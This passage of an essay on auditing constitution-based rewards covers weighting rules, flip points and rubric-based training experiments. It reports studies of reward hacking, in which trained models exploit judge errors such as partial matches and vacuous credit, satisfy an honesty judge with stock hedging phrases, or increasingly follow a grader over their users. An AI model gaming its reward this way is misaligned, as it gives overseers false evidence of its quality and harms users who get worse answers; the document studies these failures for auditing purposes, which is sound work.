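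Vetoes cause a similar problem. *CARE* (2026) adds criteria during training to block reward hacking. It multiplies the ordinary reward by 1 if a response passes all of these criteria and by 0 if it fails any. A response that would have earned 0.8 but fails two of them gets 0. Correcting only one failure leaves the reward at 0, so a test that changes one score at a time would make both failures look irrelevant.

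Other rules let one verdict change the value of another. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) adjusts each criterion's score for its dependence on other criteria before adding the scores up. A response might get less credit for stating a dose if it has named the wrong drug. A single verdict can therefore affect several terms in the sum.

*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) treats criteria like exam questions of varying difficulty instead of adding up points. The reward is the level of quality that best explains which criteria a response passes and fails. Two responses that pass the same number of criteria can therefore get different rewards. In one version of the method, this happened for 83.3% of such pairs on medical prompts and 39.3% on science prompts. Averaged over four datasets, the trained model scored 1.7 points higher on meeting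 criteria than a model trained with an ordinary points total. The method assumes that all the criteria reflect one underlying quality, which may suit a medical checklist but is a poor fit for a constitution whose principles sometimes conflict.

When a program calculates the result from the scores, an auditor can still test how a particular score affected it. For example, the auditor can set A's honesty score equal to B's and rerun the formula to see whether A would still have won. The answer is exact even when there is no unique way to divide the result into contributions from each principle. This test doesn't work when a judge gives its own overall verdict, because the verdict may not follow from the scores listed beside it. The auditor then has to edit the response and have the judge evaluate it again, and it is difficult to edit a response for one principle without affecting others.

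### From one update to the finished model

In the simplest case, the trace can extend from the advantage to the parameter update. The derivation by Girgis and colleagues implies that a GRPO update without clipping is a sum of separate parameter adjustments, one for each principle. Real training usually uses an optimizer with momentum, so the change at each step also reflects earlier batches.

These adjustments can conflict. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues that GDPO is still a form of implicit weighting and lets conflicting preferences interfere with each other in the update. Honesty and helpfulness could both make large contributions for thousands of steps while their effects on the parameters largely cancel out.

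A principle can also stop contributing because the model has learned it. Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-1.5B on mathematics problems with equal weights on correctness and staying under 4,000 tokens. The length score was almost perfect after about 100 of the 500 steps, while correctness dropped at first. From then on, most groups would have contained no overlong responses, so length would have contributed nothing to their updates. An auditor who sampled only the later logs might conclude that length had hardly mattered, although it had already changed how the model wrote.

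A principle with a high average score can still affect training. If one response in a group of 16 is too long, separate normalization gives it −3.75 on length and each of the others +0.25. A principle can therefore have no effect in nearly every group and still lead to severe penalties for rare failures. Auditors should sample logs from the whole run and look separately at groups where a usually constant score varied.

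Even with a complete set of contributions, an auditor can't determine what the model would have been like without a principle. Each update changes the responses the model writes next, and those responses determine which scores vary in later updates, so removing honesty's contributions from the log doesn't reproduce a run trained without honesty. To find out, a developer has to train a second model with the weight on honesty set to zero, ideally more than once, because even two runs with identical settings can turn out differently.

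A model that becomes more honest and a model that learns to satisfy the honesty judge may also produce the same log, since both may write the same responses in training and receive the same advantages. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tested for this difference using four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at successive stages of a training run that included no safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader would reward one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then tested which it followed. Later versions followed the grader more. In a run like that, a trace could correctly attribute thousands of updates to the honesty principle while the model was learning to work out what the judge rewards.

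## Contesting the weight given to a principle

An auditor who traces a batch of updates may find that helpfulness outweighed honesty in most of the close comparisons. Whether that is a fault depends on how much honesty ought to count. Anyone arguing for a different weight needs to know the current weight in the developer's configuration file, the scale it applies to, which comparisons would come out differently under another weight, and how the trained model would change.

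### What "twice as much" means

Suppose a developer announces that honesty counts twice as much as helpfulness, and sets weights of 2/3 and 1/3. On the developer's prompts, the judge gives nearly every response between 0.8 and 0.9 for honesty, while helpfulness scores run from 0.2 to 0.9. Honesty can then add at most 0.07 to the gap in reward between two responses, while helpfulness can add 0.23, so helpfulness will determine which response gets the higher reward in most comparisons. If the developer stretched the honesty scale so that 0.8 became 0 and 0.9 became 1, honesty could add up to 0.67, even though the announced weights would be the same.

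Decision analysts faced this problem when they advised on choices such as where to build a power plant. *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (Keeney and Raiffa, 1976) sets out ways for a decision maker to work through trade-offs between conflicting aims. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) defines a trade-off as how much someone must gain on one objective to make up for doing worse on another. In a weighted sum, the weights determine that amount. According to *A Comparison of Weighting Methods in Power Plant Siting* (1980), they have to be proportional to the value of a one-unit change in each score. With weights of 2/3 for honesty and 1/3 for helpfulness, a gain of 0.2 in helpfulness makes up for a loss of 0.1 in honesty. A challenger can dispute that trade-off, as long as they have seen what an answer that scores 0.1 lower for honesty looks like.

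Analysts often set each scale to run from the worst available option to the best. The weight on an objective should then grow in proportion to the distance between the two, but people tend not to adjust their weights this way. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, found that when people stated directly how important each attribute was, their weights didn't change with the range. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, found some adjustment, but less than the theory requires. *The Benefits of Global Scaling in Multicriteria Decision Analysis* (2009) puts their average adjustment at 0.34 on an index where 1 is full adjustment.

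These people weren't necessarily confused. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, concluded that people have a plausible range in mind when they judge importance, and see no reason to change their answer when the available options shift a little. But a developer who asks the public how important honesty is will get weights based on a range that only the respondents know.

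A better question uses *swing weights*. The developer shows people real answers that score 0.8 and 0.9 for honesty, and others that score 0.2 and 0.9 for helpfulness, then asks which improvement matters more and by how much. *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight* compared four methods experimentally and found that weights from swing weighting and explicit trade-offs responded significantly more to each attribute's range than direct ratings of importance did.

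The training algorithm can undo this work. As the previous section explained, some algorithms put each score on a common scale within every group of responses before applying the weights. Ichihara and colleagues proved that this makes the ranking of responses independent of the original units, which isn't true of GRPO. This is convenient when one score runs from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 100, but it also makes the exchange rate between principles change from prompt to prompt. Suppose honesty has a weight of 2 and helpfulness a weight of 1. If the standard deviation within a group is 0.05 for honesty and 0.2 for helpfulness, losing 0.1 in honesty cancels out gaining 0.8 in helpfulness. If the standard deviations are swapped, the same loss cancels out a gain of only 0.05. Fischer's participants made the same mistake of keeping the weights fixed while the ranges changed, but here the algorithm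 does it automatically.

### Finding the flip point

Once the scale is clear, a challenger can work out which comparisons depend on the weight. Suppose response A scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.4 for avoiding harm, while response B scores 0.5 and 0.9. The weight is w on helpfulness and 1 − w on avoiding harm. A leads by 0.4 on helpfulness and B leads by 0.5 on avoiding harm, so A gets the higher reward only if

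0.4w > 0.5(1 − w), which means w > 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56

This is the pair's *flip point*. A wins at both 0.9 and 0.7, so a developer who uses 0.9 and a critic who wants 0.7 have nothing to argue about in this case. But if the developer uses 0.6 and the critic wants 0.5, the choice of weight determines which response the model learns from.

Errors in the scores move the flip point. If B should have scored 1.0 for avoiding harm, the flip point rises to 0.60. If A should have scored 0.5 instead of 0.4, it falls to 0.50. An error of 0.1 in one score can therefore move the flip point to either end of the disputed range, 0.5 to 0.6. When the disagreement is this small, the critic would do better to check the scores first.

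With more than two principles, the answer also depends on what happens to the other weights. In the painkiller example from the first section, honesty had a weight of 0.3 and the confident response led by 0.05. If the other weights stay fixed, honesty needs a weight of 0.425 to reverse the result. If they shrink in proportion so that the total remains 1, it needs only 0.38. A proposal to "raise honesty to 0.4" would therefore reverse the result if the other weights shrink in this way but not if they stay fixed, and the proposal doesn't specify which.

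An auditor can check every pair in the training log for a flip point, the weight at which the winning response changes. Suppose that in 7,000 of 10,000 pairs, one response is at least as good on both principles, so no positive weights can change the winner. Of the remaining 3,000, 240 have flip points between 0.5 and 0.6. Moving the weight from 0.6 to 0.5 reverses those 240 comparisons, or 2.4% of the total, and the people arguing about the change can read them. They may find that most are medical questions, or that the judge mis-scored half of them.

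### Forecasting what a new weight would do

Counting reversed pairs gives only a rough forecast of the model's behaviour. Liu and colleagues also ran their mathematics experiment, which scored correctness and length, on the larger DeepSeek-R1-7B. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and tried weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 on length. Before training, 85.6% of the model's answers to problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, were too long. Training with equal weights cut this share to 2.1% under GRPO and 0.2% under GDPO. Lowering the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share by at most 1.3 percentage points, and it rose clearly only at 0.25.

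The possible rewards show why someone might have expected even less.

| Answer | Length weight 0.75 | Length weight 0.5 | Length weight 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 1.75 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Correct but too long | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong but short | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Wrong and too long | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The order is the same in every column, so none of these changes flips any pair. In groups where the answers are all correct or all wrong, only length varies, and its weight cancels out under GRPO. The weight matters only in mixed groups, where it changes the size of the gaps. A count of flipped pairs would have predicted the small effects at 0.75 and 0.5 quite well, but not the larger one at 0.25.

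Liu and colleagues attribute the weak response to difficulty, since the model can learn to write short answers much faster than correct ones. Changing the rule for combining rewards worked better than changing the weight. When they gave credit for length only if the answer was also correct, the share of overlong AIME answers rose to 29.2% under GRPO and 12.3% under GDPO, while accuracy improved from 50.2% to 53.3% and from 53.1% to 57.7%. Under that rule, lowering the length weight also steadily raised the share of overlong answers. A critic who thinks a principle counts for too much should therefore consider asking for a different combining rule.

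A developer may also have good reasons to train with weights that differ from the ones it endorses. Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, point out that a model may meet an important criterion every time or be unable to meet it, and that in either case the criterion's score provides no training signal. Their method keeps the human-assigned weights for judging the finished model, but during training it moves weight towards criteria on which the model's current responses differ. It beat ordinary GRPO in 24 of 30 comparisons and reached the same level of performance in 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps. Yazdani and colleagues support the idea by proving that, under their statistical model, no fixed set of points is the most informative at every level of quality once the criteria behave differently.

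Methods that adapt weights during training make sense, but they give each criterion two weights, the published one and the one applied in training. A critic could win the argument about the published weight and see no change in training, because the adaptive rule was already giving the criterion a higher or lower weight than the published one. The developer would have to disclose the target weights, the adaptive rule and the weights it produced.

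### Reweighting Anthropic's constitution

Gaebler and colleagues provide the best test so far of whether changing a principle's weight changes the corresponding behaviour. They started with the baseline weights fitted to their three models (Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS), changed a few at a time, and fine-tuned each model on the responses that then scored highest. The prompts, candidate responses and training procedure stayed the same, so only the weights could account for differences in the training responses.

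The political test used 2,000 questions on 25 contested American topics, some worded neutrally and others with a left-leaning or right-leaning slant. The researchers raised the weight on conservative argument and lowered the weight on liberal argument equally. They measured each change in standard deviations of the baseline reward across the candidate responses, which is a sensible way to handle the problem of scale. At a setting of 1, a response that scores one point higher on conservative argument and one point lower on liberal argument gains one standard deviation. They tried settings from −3 to 3, as well as an "infinite" setting that picks the most one-sided candidate and uses the other criteria only to break ties.

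An OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then rated how liberal or conservative the trained models' answers would seem to Americans, on a scale from −3 to 3. All three models moved in the intended direction. The change carried over to seven topics that the researchers had kept out of training, including abortion, guns, climate and religion. Training could push Gemma and Qwen at least as far as the most liberal and most conservative of the existing models tested for comparison.

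For helpfulness, the researchers raised the weights on four criteria, such as engaging with the user's final goals and treating the user as an intelligent adult, and left the harm weights unchanged. They took prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of paired responses, using only pairs in which the more helpful response was also less safe. Each pool held the two original responses, a toned-down version of the harmful one and a refusal. As these weights rise, more prompts pass their flip points and the selected response moves from the refusal towards the harmful answer. The resulting rise in both helpfulness and harmfulness, mentioned in the first section, extended to kinds of harm absent from training, such as psychological manipulation and insults.

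The two changes interfered with each other only a little. The researchers trained models on 33 combinations of political and helpfulness settings. Changing the political weights left harmfulness fairly stable. Raising helpfulness mostly preserved the order of the models from liberal to conservative, but it made some of them more liberal, especially Gemma when its weights strongly favoured conservative argument. Gaebler and colleagues find this unsurprising, since judgements about harm are partly political. Someone who asked only for more helpfulness might still be dismayed by the political shift.

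Scores on tests of knowledge and instruction following were broadly stable across the settings. Each test had 200 questions, so a score of 70% has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, and a modest loss could go unnoticed. Qwen and GPT-OSS generally scored below their untrained versions on instruction following at every setting, which suggests that fine-tuning weakened this ability whatever the weights were.

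These results are encouraging, and more orderly than those of Liu and colleagues. The fixed pools probably explain much of the difference. The researchers wrote the candidates to vary on the behaviour they wanted to change, so each pool always contained candidates that a new weight could favour. In reinforcement learning, a model may find a way to raise the reward that no candidate in the pool contained. The experiments also changed the weights on only eight of the 89 criteria in use, counting the two for sycophancy described below, with one training run per setting. They can't rule out effects on behaviour that nobody scored, which a later section discusses.

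### A weight with the wrong sign

The most useful finding for an auditor is the positive weight on sycophancy in Gemma's baseline, described earlier. Nobody chose that weight, and a single-number reward would have included the same preference with no label.

The sign of a weight is much easier to contest than its size. People can disagree over whether honesty should have a weight of 0.3 or 0.4, but nobody who accepts the constitution can defend a positive weight for flattery. The sign still needs checking, because correlated scores make fitted weights unstable, as an earlier section showed, and a weight near zero can come out positive by chance. Anyone can use the released rankings to refit the model on repeated random samples of the data and see how often the sign changes.

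The researchers corrected the weight by subtracting a penalty from it. They applied the same penalty to performative independence, the criterion for disagreeing with the user for show. They tried penalties of 0.5, 1 and 2 standard deviations of the baseline reward, and an infinite penalty. An auditor should look at the weight that remains. For example, if the fitted bonus had been 0.4 standard deviations, a penalty of 0.5 would have left a net weight of just −0.1.

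The researchers tested the result by having each model rate a piece of work from 1 to 5 twice, once after the user said they liked it and once after they said they disliked it. A model that ignored the user's opinion would show an average difference of zero between the two ratings. The training data included poems and mathematical solutions but no written arguments. In all three models, larger penalties substantially reduced the difference on new poems and solutions, and also on arguments. At the stronger settings, the difference was smaller than in the existing models tested for comparison. Some difference remained because, even with a large penalty, the more sycophantic of two responses can still be chosen if the judge mistakenly gives it the lower sycophancy score. Averaging several scores for each response would help more than raising the penalty again.

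The sign constraints described earlier remove the need to check every sign by hand, which would be tedious for a long constitution. When the researchers repeated their analyses with the constrained weights, the results were similar. On the helpfulness and harm prompts, the constrained rewards for Gemma and Qwen still ranked responses much as established neural reward models did, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.91. By that measure the constraints did little harm, but agreement with reward models that may themselves favour flattery is weak evidence of quality. Where the data favour sycophancy, the constrained weight will probably end up at zero, which removes the bonus for flattery but does not penalise it.

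### When the criteria can't express a bias

Gaebler and colleagues also tested whether separate scores could keep out a bias inserted into the preference data. They gave each model a description of a person and asked it to recommend one of two jobs. Women made up at least 90% of workers in one job and at most 10% in the other. The descriptions came in pairs that differed only in the person's name and pronouns.

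The models' original preferences matched gender stereotypes 52% to 58% of the time. The researchers then took each preference that went against the stereotype and reversed it with probability q, which they raised in steps from 0 to 1. At q = 1, every label favoured the stereotype. They trained five neural reward models on these labels, refitted the weights on the constitution's criteria, and used each reward to select responses for fine-tuning.

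Language models trained with the neural rewards made substantially more stereotyped recommendations as q rose. They also became more likely to recommend films rated more highly by people of the named person's gender, though the biased data contained no films. Models trained with the criteria changed little on either task, with or without sign constraints.

This is because the discrimination score shows that gender changed an answer but not whom the change favoured. A negative weight on the score discourages unequal treatment and a positive weight encourages it, whichever gender benefits. No weight on it can specifically favour women for nursing jobs and men for engineering jobs, so the biased labels could have little effect unless some other criterion happened to correlate with the stereotype.

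The comparison somewhat favoured the criteria. The researchers fitted the criteria's weights to 200 job preferences and 600 unaltered rankings from the other experiments, but fine-tuned the neural reward models on 400 job preferences only. The unaltered rankings may have helped keep the weights stable. The explanation that a reward can't learn a prejudice no criterion describes is still convincing, but it also implies that the reward can't learn a sound judgement no criterion describes.

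### Whose weights should stand

The case for fitting weights to people's choices is that a person may reliably pick the better of two answers without being able to say why. Decision analysts' experience with ranges also suggests that the weights people state are unreliable. But a fitted weight reflects whatever influenced the raters, including habits they would disown.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) supports both arguments. It analyses PRISM, a public dataset in which people born in 75 countries used sliders to say how important seven qualities of AI responses were to them, then rated up to four models' answers to each of their opening prompts. The analysis covers 1,396 people and 29,347 responses. The table shows how many points a one-standard-deviation increase in selected features added to a rating on a 100-point scale, after accounting for the prompt,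 the model and the other features.

| Feature of the response | Change in rating |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Similarity to the prompt | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Cautionary phrases | +0.05 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | −2.14 |

Length had the largest effect on the ratings, though none of the sliders mentioned it. Weights fitted to these ratings would include a large reward for long answers that nobody asked for in the survey. Part of that reward may be legitimate, since people also perceived longer answers as more factual and informative, and the median answer was 57 words, which often leaves something out. We can't tell from the ratings how much of the effect comes from usefulness and how much from padding.

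People who called a quality important gave hardly any extra weight to the text feature meant to capture it, an average of 0.09 points with a confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.25. The features may have been poor measures. For example, the researchers measured how factual an answer was by counting numbers and capitalized words. When they instead used other participants' opinions of how strong each model was on a quality, people who valued that quality did favour the models considered strong on it. In an analysis that included both measures, the average effect was 0.85 for the models' reputations and 0.00 for the text features. Models' reputations for different qualities were highly correlated, at 0.92 on average, but the effect disappeared when priorities were matched to the wrong qualities.

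People's priorities are real, but a slider is a poor way to turn them into weights. People use it to rate importance directly, without a range of outcomes to compare, and the average ratings for helpfulness and factuality were both near 90 out of 100. Concrete comments worked better. People who had asked for shorter answers in written feedback on other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings, even when they had made the requests first. Developers who want to know how much brevity should count should ask people specifically about it.

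Averages also hide disagreement. The average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation between people of 0.17. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people prefer shorter answers, other things being equal. But Chen and colleagues couldn't reliably identify those people. The median person had only six conversations, and weights estimated from one half of a person's conversations had a correlation of just 0.02 with weights estimated from the other half. Adding personal information improved predictions of which response a person would prefer by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of everyone's shared preferences improved them by 1.11 points. Users who think the standard weights are wrong for them will therefore have to argue their case, since they can't rely on their past ratings to prove it.

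An advantage of setting weights openly is that somebody has to defend them. The developer can change them without collecting new preferences, and a critic knows whom to ask for reasons. When weights are fitted, the developer can avoid defending them by saying that the data produced them. In Gaebler and colleagues' baseline, the data didn't even come from people, since each model had ranked the responses itself. Fitting is still a good way to get a first draft of 89 weights, which no committee could confidently write from scratch. The constitution should then set each weight's sign, and people should decide the sizes that are disputed.

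A developer could use flip points to ask people what the weight on helpfulness should be. The developer could show them responses A and B from the earlier example, which have a flip point of 0.56, matched for length, and ask which one the model should learn from. If they choose B, the weight should be below 0.56. If they choose the more helpful response in another pair with a flip point of 0.45, the weight should be above 0.45. A few dozen such choices could narrow the range considerably, and people can read the answers they are choosing between. The choices may conflict. If people pick the more helpful response where the flip point is 0.6 and the safer one where it is 0.5, no single weight fits both choices. Either some of the scores are wrong or the right trade-off differs between the two prompts, and the developer would have to find out which before defending any weight.

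## Comparing the constitution with what the trained model does

Agreeing on the weights doesn't guarantee that training will produce the intended model. To check, an auditor compares the constitution's text, the per-principle scores used in training, and the trained model's behaviour.

Suppose a model's constitution includes a principle against overstating certainty, and the training judge gives credit to any answer containing a phrase like "the evidence is limited". By the end of training, almost every answer contains the phrase and the average honesty score has risen from 0.60 to 0.95, but the answers state their claims as confidently as before. Training appears successful in the log, and the wording of the criterion may match the constitution perfectly. Someone can find the failure only by testing the model's behaviour against the constitution.

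### Designing an independent test

An auditor should base the test on the constitution, not the training criteria. Reusing those criteria with the same judge would only repeat the reward measurement, including any mistakes in the reward, on new prompts. To test the passage on certainty, the auditor could write prompts in which a user demands a firm answer on weak evidence, then show a judge the passage itself and ask whether each response complies.

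That judge should come from a different model family from the training judge. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a judge from the Doubao family supplied the rewards for training models on medical questions. Before training, a judge from the same family passed answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed on about a quarter of the physician-written criteria. After training, this happened on nearly half of them. The Doubao judge also rated the answers as worse after training, but by a smaller margin.

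Running the test at intervals during training also helps. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained the open model Qwen3 8B on medical criteria with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, that judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the model's answers to HealthBench-Hard, a separate set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. Both scores rose at first. Around step 240, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the training judge's climbed to 72%. The gap widened from 29 points to as much as 44.

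The shape of the two curves is better evidence than the size of the gap. A judge that always scores 20 points too high raises its whole curve, but this can't make one curve rise while the other falls. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this reasoning fails if the stronger judge's errors change as the model changes. For example, a judge that marked down long answers would give falling scores as answers grew longer, even if the advice stayed sound. People should therefore read a sample of responses from before and after the peak.

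### Rewards that rise on the judge's mistakes

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the most detailed account of how a model exploits per-criterion scores. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, each with its own weighted list of criteria. In each domain, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, with all other settings the same. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then scored the responses on the same criteria, without influencing training.

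Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and asked how many the panel rejected:

share wrongly credited = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

For example, if the judge credits four new criteria with weights of 5, 3, 1 and 1, and the whole panel rejects the first and last, the share is 6/10, or 60%. This estimate is cautious because a criterion counts as rejected only if every panel member rejects it.

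| Training judge | Domain | Agreement with panel before training | New credits the panel rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The high starting figures don't necessarily mean that the model was already exploiting the judge, because random judging errors are overrepresented among newly credited criteria. Suppose a response fails the same 70 of 100 criteria at two successive checkpoints, and the judge wrongly passes a random 10% of those failures each time. On average, 6.3 failures will be newly credited at the second checkpoint. If the model has also learned to meet five more criteria, 56% of the new credits are wrong, but if it has learned only two, 76% are wrong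 with the same judge error rate. The share of wrong credits can therefore rise just because real progress has slowed.

This can't be the whole explanation, because with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training reward kept rising after the panel's reward levelled off. A constant rate of random error would not produce that. On HealthBench, the larger benchmark that HealthBench-Hard comes from, the medical model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern with the weak judge.

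The researchers had GPT-5.4 describe the cause of each of 53,447 wrong credits, then grouped the descriptions into three types.

- *Partial matches* made up 36.0%. A criterion asks for a drug's dose and its daily maximum, and the judge passes an answer that gives only the dose.
- *Unstated content* made up 34.6%. The answer never says that the drug can raise blood pressure, but the judge infers it from the context.
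- *Loose matches* made up 29.4%. The judge accepts a related idea, or an answer on the right topic, in place of the specific claim.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. Partial matches were the most common type, even though the judge was instructed to fail a criterion if any part of it was missing. Clearer instructions may therefore not be enough, and a developer who wants fewer partial matches probably has to split the criterion.

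In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) tested whether credit depends on the required content. They took 1,000 responses that a judge had credited and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met one criterion while keeping the generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When they deleted generic statements instead, the figures were 93.1% and 95.0%. Deleting the required content therefore lowered GPT-4o-mini's pass rate by only 11 points more than deleting generic statements did. GPT-5.5 may have missed some of the required content, but probably not enough to explain figures this high.

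They call the result *vacuous credit*. In one case, a patient asked how often to have check-ups after a stent procedure, and a criterion required the model to ask where the patient lived. The model only said that guidelines vary by region, and the judge marked the criterion as met. The same could easily happen with a constitution's criteria. A model that says "I want to be transparent about my limits" may get credit for honesty without naming any limit.

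An auditor can't always run a panel of three frontier judges at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that can be computed from the model's probabilities instead. They put the criteria in the prompt, had the model write ten responses, and measured how much less likely it would have been to write them without the criteria. This difference shrinks as the model learns to meet the criteria unprompted. It tracked the panel's reward closely within each run, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's peak. When the training judge was weak, its reward didn't work as a warning sign, because it was highest at or near the end of every run.

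### A strong judge with an incomplete list

Mahmoud and colleagues' second main result is more troubling because it doesn't depend on a weak judge. They compared the original model with the medical model trained using GPT-OSS-120B. The three panel members preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the criteria, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't.

Their ratings on a seven-point scale suggest why:

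| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

About 90% of the weight was on criteria that reward a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% was on criteria that penalize errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should include is much easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong. During training, the share of criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for those that reward content and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for those that penalize it. Responses also grew longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. An auditor can add up the weight on each kind of criterion before training starts.

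The constitution-based criteria of Gaebler and colleagues name many undesirable behaviours, so they may be less lopsided than these lists. The result also relies on the panel's overall preferences, whereas human experts had checked how well the panel judged individual criteria, which is a different task from choosing the better answer. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives a reason for caution, because its two judges, working without criteria, agreed in medicine but not in science. In medicine, both preferred the untrained model, in 65.7% and 93.6% of comparisons. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred it in 1.2% of comparisons and GPT-5.6 Luna in 90.3%, so either judge alone would have given a clear result, but in opposite directions.

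*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also disputes the cause, attributing much of the damage to the weighted sum, which lets easy criteria offset a missed critical one. The researchers trained Qwen3 4B on medical questions and measured its *coverage* (its score on detailed criteria like those used in training) and its *appropriateness* (its score on physicians' criteria kept out of training). Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which requires that the advice to seek care not be buried in text.

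The incentive was visible before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and rescored them. Naming an item from the checklist without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Recommending a needless, risky test did not lower the reward. Any auditor with access to the judge and the combining rule could run this check before training.

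### Remedies and their cost to an audit

The most obvious remedy is a stronger training judge. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, it cut the decline in overall quality by about half in medicine and about four-fifths in science. Other remedies change how the judge gives credit or how the program combines that credit.

To prevent vacuous credit, Fan and Yoon have the judge give three scores for each criterion: whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts, so a response that scores 0.9, 0 and 0.8 gets 0. As with the minimum rules described earlier, an auditor can see from the log why a response lost credit. The full method also rewrites criteria and adjusts weights during training. It raised Qwen3 8B's accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, from 70.0% with ordinary GRPO to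 76.8%, but DAPO, a different training algorithm, reached 76.6% without these changes. Switching off the evidence checks lowered Qwen3 4B's score on HealthBench-Hard by 1.22 points in a single run. The method also rewrote or relabelled 45% of its HealthBench criteria during training, so an auditor would need every version to interpret the scores.

Yang and colleagues' remedy is to leave out a random selection of criteria at each step, so that a trick for satisfying one criterion isn't rewarded every time. All responses to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, which keeps the comparison fair. Dropping about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on the medical benchmark and from 50.4% to 57.4% on the science one. Dropping 30% to 50% worked best. The gains came mostly from slowing the decline. In medicine, the best score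 at any point was about the same with dropout (31.5%) as without it (31.2%), so a developer who stopped training when the score peaked would have gained little from dropout.

Duplicate criteria weaken the method, because if three criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. Dropping similar criteria together solves this and improved the results further. The adaptive weighting proposed by Tyagi and colleagues, which favours criteria on which the current responses differ, scored 27.0% on the medical benchmark, worse than making no change. Concentrating the reward on a few criteria may strengthen the incentive to exploit them.

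Dropout suits an audit fairly well. The judge still scores every criterion, so the full list of scores remains available. The program uses the prompt's identifier and the step number to choose which criteria count, so an auditor can reconstruct the selection. An auditor without the selection would include contributions from criteria that had no effect on that update.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes ProRubric, a method that sorts a checklist's criteria into two to five groups, such as ruling out an emergency and deciding where to send the patient. A response earns credit for a group only if it meets all the group's criteria and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. If responses meet a group's critical criterion only 10% of the time, adding an easy item earns them at most a tenth of the group's weight on average. The table shows the results for Qwen3 4B.

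| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping the unchanged criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and ProRubric recovered slightly more, but shortening the answers hardly helped. The first two results support the argument about adding up scores. Most of the loss remains, though, and Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation that the lists omit important failures could still account for much of it.

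ProRubric's judge returns one verdict per group, so grouping removes the separate scores that an audit relies on. The single overall score, which did just as well, removes them too. With grouping, the judge must also check several requirements at once, which is how partial matches arise. As a compromise, the judge could score each criterion separately, and a program could withhold credit unless the whole group passes. The experiments didn't test this, but it would keep the separate scores in the log.

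### Testing models against published documents

The experiments above used criteria written for individual prompts. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) instead tested commercial models against their developers' documents, using 46 statements from OpenAI's Model Spec, 49 from Anthropic's 2023 constitution and the 23 rules for DeepMind's Sparrow. GPT-4.1 generated candidate prompts for each statement, and the researchers selected 20 of them. Each developer's model then judged whether its own responses followed the developer's document. The researchers call this agreement *three-way consistency*. Anthropic scored 0.816, OpenAI 0.759 and Google 0.64.

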